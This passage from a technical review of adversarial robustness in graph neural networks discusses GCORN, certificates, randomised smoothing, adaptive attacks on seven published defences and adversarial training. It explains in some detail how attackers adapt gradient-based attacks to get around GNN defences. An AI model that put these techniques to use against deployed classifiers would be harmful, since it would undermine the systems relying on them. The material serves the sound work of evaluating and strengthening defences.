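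The theorem's norms also match GCORN's design only loosely. They are the largest sums of absolute values along a row or column of W, whereas orthonormality limits singular values. A column with 1,433 entries and Euclidean length 1 can still have an absolute sum of up to about 38. GCORN's design follows more directly from the singular-value bound for the linear GCN.

To estimate vulnerability, Abbahaddou and colleagues sample random feature changes. They draw the size r of the change between 0 and ε, with density proportional to rᴷ⁻¹ for K features, then draw a change of that size. With Cora's 1,433 features, 99% of the samples have r above 0.996ε, so the test essentially uses random noise of a fixed size. GCORN had the lowest estimated vulnerability of the networks compared, both on Cora and on OGBN-Arxiv, a citation graph of about 170,000 computer science papers.

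Such a test can miss nearly all the damage an attacker could do. On the graph with four links per node, suppose each node's features change by a vector of length ε. If the directions are random, the typical shift of a node's seven class scores is at most 0.02 εσ₁, because averaging cancels much of the noise and most of the rest lies in directions that W maps to zero. If the attacker chooses the directions, the shift is εσ₁, about 50 times as much. Abbahaddou and colleagues prove a lemma that expected robustness implies worst-case robustness. But worst-case robustness usually means that no permitted change succeeds, and expected robustness implies this only if the probability of failure is zero.

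### GCORN under feature attacks

Abbahaddou and colleagues also measured accuracy under three kinds of feature change. They added Gaussian noise at two strengths, ran a white-box PGD attack with a perturbation rate of 15%, and used Nettack on 40 correctly classified nodes per graph. The comparison included AirGNN and Parseval regularisation, an older method that also pushes weight matrices towards orthonormality.

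| Attack | Graph | GCN | AirGNN | Parseval | GCORN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger noise | Cora | 41.7% | 53.7% | 55.3% | 57.6% |
| PGD | Cora | 54.1% | 68.2% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
| PGD | CiteSeer | 52.3% | 59.3% | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| PGD | PubMed | 66.1% | 70.8% | 68.9% | 72.3% |
| PGD | OGBN-Arxiv | 67.5% | 55.7% | 67.6% | 68.1% |
| Nettack | Cora | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 68.3% |
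| Nettack | CiteSeer | 55.8% | 67.5% | 69.2% | 77.5% |
| Nettack | PubMed | 60.0% | 69.2% | 68.3% | 70.8% |
| Nettack | OGBN-Arxiv | 49.2% | 56.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

GCORN beat the ordinary GCN in every row, including by 17 points under PGD on Cora. Parseval regularisation achieved much of the same gain, so controlling the weights seems to matter more than the particular method. With 40 targets, each node accounts for 2.5 points, so several of the Nettack differences between defences amount to less than one node.

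PGD did less damage to the GCN on Cora than the stronger random noise did. Either PGD had a much smaller budget or its search was weak, so the PGD rows are poor evidence about the worst case. Nettack has the same limitation noted for AirGNN, because it normally computes its changes on a linear substitute model.

### Shrinking the weights

Mafi and colleagues' objection to penalising σ₁ applies to any defence that reports a smaller bound, because smaller weights also shrink the margins. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) formally states that, for any ℓp norm, the certified radius is proportional to the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. A smaller constant therefore increases the certified radius only if the margin shrinks by a smaller factor.

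*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in bounds, explains that if training ignores margins, a network with Lipschitz constant 1 has tiny margins, so its certificates are correct but close to zero. The remedy is a loss function that rewards large margins. For example, *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) trains weight-constrained networks with a hinge loss, which penalises every wrong class whose score comes within a set distance of the correct class's score.

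GCORN does more than rescale W. It also makes the singular values equal, which can increase the certified radius. Suppose W has singular values 4 and 1, and two classes differ only along the weaker direction, where their margin is m. The certified radius is then m/(4√2). If both singular values are 1, the margin is still m but the radius is four times as large. However, training may have made some directions weak because they carry noise, and orthonormality makes them as strong as the rest.

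The objection doesn't apply to accuracy under attack, because rescaling all the scores changes no prediction. The 17-point gain on Cora therefore can't come from smaller weights alone. Comparing each node's ratio of margin to bound in a GCN and in GCORN would answer the objection directly.

### Certificates for papers with 0/1 words

A product of singular values is a crude bound, since it allows for fractional changes that no attacker could make to 0/1 features. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave the first certificates for GCNs against feature changes. Their attacker may flip at most Q entries in total and at most q in any one paper. For a target with predicted class y* and a rival class y, they look for the worst-case margin

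minimum over permitted X̃ of [ score of y* − score of y ]

If it is positive for every rival class, no permitted set of flips can change the prediction.

In a linear GCN the minimum is easy to find, because each flip contributes separately. In the graph with four links per node, if each flip can change the weight difference by at most 1, a flip lowers the target's margin by at most 0.2 at the target itself, 0.08 one link away and 0.04 two links away. The attacker starts with the most effective flips. With q = 14 (about 1% of Cora's words), the largest losses of margin are as follows.

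| Total budget Q | Loss of margin, MLP | Loss of margin, linear GCN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 14 | 5.7 |
| 238 | 14 | 14 |

At Q = 238, the attacker can use the full allowance at all 17 papers, so averaging no longer helps. This is the difference between a total budget and a per-node budget, for 0/1 features.

The ReLU in a real GCN makes the search hard, so Zügner and Günnemann solve an easier problem whose answer is never higher than the true one. They first compute the lowest and highest input, R and S, that each ReLU can receive under the permitted changes. If R and S have the same sign, the ReLU is linear over that range and needs no approximation. Otherwise, they let its output take any value between the true one and the straight line that runs from 0 at input R to S at input S. With R = −1 and S = 3, for example, an input of 1 may produce anything from 1 to 1.5.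 They also let the 0/1 feature entries take fractional values.

The result is a linear programme, which standard methods solve efficiently. Zügner and Günnemann proved that it has an optimal solution in which all the feature entries are 0 or 1, so relaxing the entries doesn't change the minimum. If the minimum is positive, the node is certified as robust. If not, that solution is a set of feature flips that one can try on the actual network. If the flips change the prediction, the node is provably not robust. Otherwise, whether it is robust remains unknown.

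For networks with ordinary training, the method certified only a few nodes, so averaging alone left most nodes without a guarantee. Many were provably vulnerable even at small budgets. Zügner and Günnemann then used the certificates in training, on both labelled and unlabelled nodes, and this increased robustness by up to a factor of four in some cases with little effect on accuracy.

### Certificates from votes over noisy copies

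Randomised smoothing takes a vote over a network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. It can certify any network because it treats the network as a black box. If the vote is clear enough, a small change to the input cannot overturn it, because the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs overlap heavily.

For graphs, the noise must keep the features sparse. If each entry in the word vector of a 19-word Cora paper flips with a probability of 5%, the paper gains about 71 random words and loses one on average. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) therefore uses two probabilities, p₊ for turning a 0 into a 1 and p₋ for turning a 1 into a 0. With p₊ = 0.001 and p₋ = 0.6, the Cora paper gains 1.4 words and loses 11.4 on average, so its word vector stays sparse.

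Suppose that the model classifies 95% of the noisy copies correctly, and the attacker adds one word. A noisy copy of the original lacks that word with probability 0.999. After the attack, a noisy copy still lacks it with probability 0.6, because the noise often deletes it. In the worst case, all the correctly classified copies lack the word, and their share falls to 0.95 × 0.6/0.999, or 57%. This is still a majority, so the certificate covers one added word. With two added words, the share could fall to 34%, so the certificate does not cover them. Deletions reduce the share less, and the certificate covers up to four deleted words.

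The method gives separate radii for additions and deletions and applies to feature and edge changes in any GNN. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) described such sparsity-aware certificates as the state of the art for GNNs and extended them to attack budgets that weight additions and deletions differently. Abbahaddou and colleagues used the method on Cora, where GCORN had higher certified accuracy than the GCN at every radius they tried.

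With this technique, a smoothing network should lose fewer votes than an MLP, because the voting noise is random and random noise is what neighbour averaging removes best. The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to a single run of the network.

*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) describes a related defence, RobustCRF, which adjusts a trained network's prediction on the assumption that similar inputs should have similar predictions. It doesn't use a vote or require retraining.

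### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Certificates for realistic budgets are often weak, so researchers test most defences by attacking them. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues examined how reliable such tests are. They surveyed 49 defences and found that virtually none had faced an attack designed against it. Before running any experiments, they chose seven of these defences, mostly the best-known of each type. The attacks in the study changed only edges, not features.

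The attacks differed because each defence hid its weakness in a different place.

| Defence | How it works | How the attack adapted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCN-Jaccard | Deletes links between papers with dissimilar words | Considered only links that the filter would keep |
| SVD-GCN | Keeps only the strongest patterns of the adjacency matrix | Weighted each link by how much of it would survive |
| Pro-GNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph | Dropped one training term, averaged over several random seeds and started from an attack on a GCN |
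| RGCN | Represents nodes by normal distributions and gives uncertain values less weight | Followed the gradient directly |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average with a soft median | Switched off a hard filtering step while searching |

The other two were GNNGuard and GRAND, a smoothing defence that randomly sets features to zero, averages the rest over neighbourhoods of several sizes, and trains an MLP to give consistent predictions. Deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the soft median.

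To test the defences fairly, Mujkanovic and colleagues retuned each one's settings to resist the new attacks without losing clean accuracy. They tested on Cora-ML and CiteSeer with five data splits, and summarised each defence by the area under its curve of accuracy against attack budget. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of an MLP, which edge attacks cannot affect.

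The adaptive attacks lowered this summary score by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN, which is not the same as losing 40 points of accuracy. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN against attacks on the whole test set. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% when the attacker could change 2% of the edges. GRAND kept some of its advantage, mainly on CiteSeer, but less than its developers had reported.

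Developing a first successful attack took about half an hour for GCN-Jaccard and three days for SVD-GCN. Attacks designed for one defence, particularly Pro-GNN, also worked against others, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test. They warn that passing it is not enough to show that a defence is robust. SVD-GCN, for example, would have partly passed a version that left out the adaptive attacks designed for it.

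There appears to be no equivalent study for feature attacks. Of the seven defences, only SVD-GCN is also presented as a defence against altered features. It truncates X as well as the adjacency matrix, but its developers tested it against feature changes only as part of Nettack's mixture of edge and feature changes. In preliminary experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues found no considerable gain over a GCN even against feature changes chosen without regard to the defence. This fits the earlier argument that truncation removes random words better than typical ones.

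Later work has used adaptive tests mainly for changes to edges. *When Witnesses Defend* (2024), which adds information about the graph's shape to a GCN, reports a PGD attack computed on the full defence, but its separate test for altered features uses Metattack.

*GPromptShield* (2026) gives a general reason why defences fail such tests. Most of them rely on a single property, such as high frequency, to separate altered data from clean data, and an attacker can constrain his changes to avoid that property. Low-pass filtering is one of these defences.

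### What an adaptive feature test needs

Mujkanovic and colleagues' method carries over to features with some changes. In a linear GCN, the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to X is

Âᴸ G Wᵀ

where G holds the derivative of the loss with respect to each node's scores. The averaging step appears in the gradient, so an attacker who differentiates through it automatically searches for changes that survive it. An attack computed on an MLP lacks this factor and may waste its budget on changes that averaging cancels.

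On a homophilic graph, neighbours mostly share a class, so their rows of G tend to point the same way and averaging preserves much of the gradient. PGD can therefore push each region of the graph towards a different wrong class. SepAttack pushes every node in the same direction, which may be why PGD beat it on the citation graphs.

Adaptive defences can leave an attacker without a useful gradient. In AirGNN, a node with β = 0 keeps its input, so the derivative of its output with respect to its neighbours is exactly zero, even if changing several neighbours together could help the attack. The soft median causes a similar problem: in the earlier example, the outlier's weight was about e⁻²⁵ times that of the others. RUNG gives distant neighbours no weight at all. The study's remedy for edges should work here too. The attacker replaces the hard step with a gentler one during the search, for example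 by raising the soft median's temperature, then tests the resulting change on the original defence. Where a formula divides by a distance, as in AirGNN and RUNG, the attacker also has to keep the divisor away from zero.

The starting point matters too, because PGD's search can get stuck, as it did on Cornell. Starting PGD from SepAttack's change and from its negative, then keeping the best result, guarantees an attack at least as strong as SepAttack's. Other useful starts are the smooth pattern of each rival class, the same change to a target and all its neighbours, and a change transferred from an undefended GCN. For AirGNN, the test should include neighbourhood changes that keep every deviation below the threshold.

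An attack on many nodes needs a carefully chosen loss function, because the attacker can keep increasing cross-entropy, the usual training loss, on nodes that are already misclassified. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead use a margin-based loss that levels off once a node is clearly misclassified.

The attacker's budget must match the type of feature. For word lists, it should count whole flips and limit them per paper, preferably with a rule like Nettack's that only allows adding words likely to occur alongside those already in the paper. For continuous features, a norm is a convenient way to measure the change. The measured robustness of smoothing differs greatly between total and per-node limits, so a test should report both, for attackers who control one node, a small share of the nodes, and the whole graph.

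Feature attacks also harm an MLP, so it isn't a suitable baseline for judging a defence against these attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest label propagation instead, which spreads the known labels along the links and doesn't use the features. If a defence scores below label propagation under attack, ignoring the features would work better than using the defence.

The adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as a transferred attack with the same budget, and far more than random noise of the same size. If it fails either check, the test may be too weak.

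### What adversarial training adds

Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the network while it learns, and adjusts the weights to classify the altered data correctly. For features, it solves

minimise over the weights [ maximum over permitted ΔX of the training loss at X + ΔX ]

If each training step uses k steps of PGD to find ΔX, training takes roughly k times as much computation, which SepAT's formula avoids. The method doesn't guarantee robustness, so the evidence that it works depends on the quality of the attack used in the final test.

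Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, showed that the usual robustness test on graphs like Cora is flawed. The test nodes are already in the training graph, so a network could memorise the clean graph, use the stored copy in place of any altered version, and be perfectly robust without learning anything useful. The argument applies to altered features as well as altered edges.

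Most of the robustness that earlier work had credited to adversarial training came from self-training, in which a first network labels the unlabelled nodes of the clean graph and a second network learns from those labels. Without self-training, adversarial training sometimes reduced robustness. GPRGNN, which learns its own filter, became almost perfectly robust to edge attacks by ignoring the edges and memorising which features went with which label. A network trained against feature attacks might instead rely on the edges.

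Gosch and colleagues therefore kept the validation and test nodes out of training. Under this stricter test, a GCN with its fixed filter gained little, but a network that could learn its filter did well. GPRGNN computes

softmax( γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + … + γ_KÂᴷH )

where H is the output of an MLP and training sets the γ coefficients. On Cora-ML, adversarial training made it about four times as robust as standard training did, measured by the loss of accuracy under attack.

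One evaluation limited how many edges the attacker could change at each node as well as in total. On Cora-ML, a budget of 5% of all edges allows 798 changes, while a node has 5.68 edges on average, so a limit on the total alone lets the attacker replace whole neighbourhoods. A limit on total feature changes has the same problem, since an ℓ2 budget of 10 is enough to replace every word in two 19-word papers.

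All of these experiments changed edges, and a filter trained against feature attacks could be quite different. Training should favour strong averaging when the attack changes a few scattered nodes, but should lower the gain at frequency zero when the attack makes a smooth change to the whole graph. A network trained on only one of these attacks could become more vulnerable to the other, so the final test should include both.
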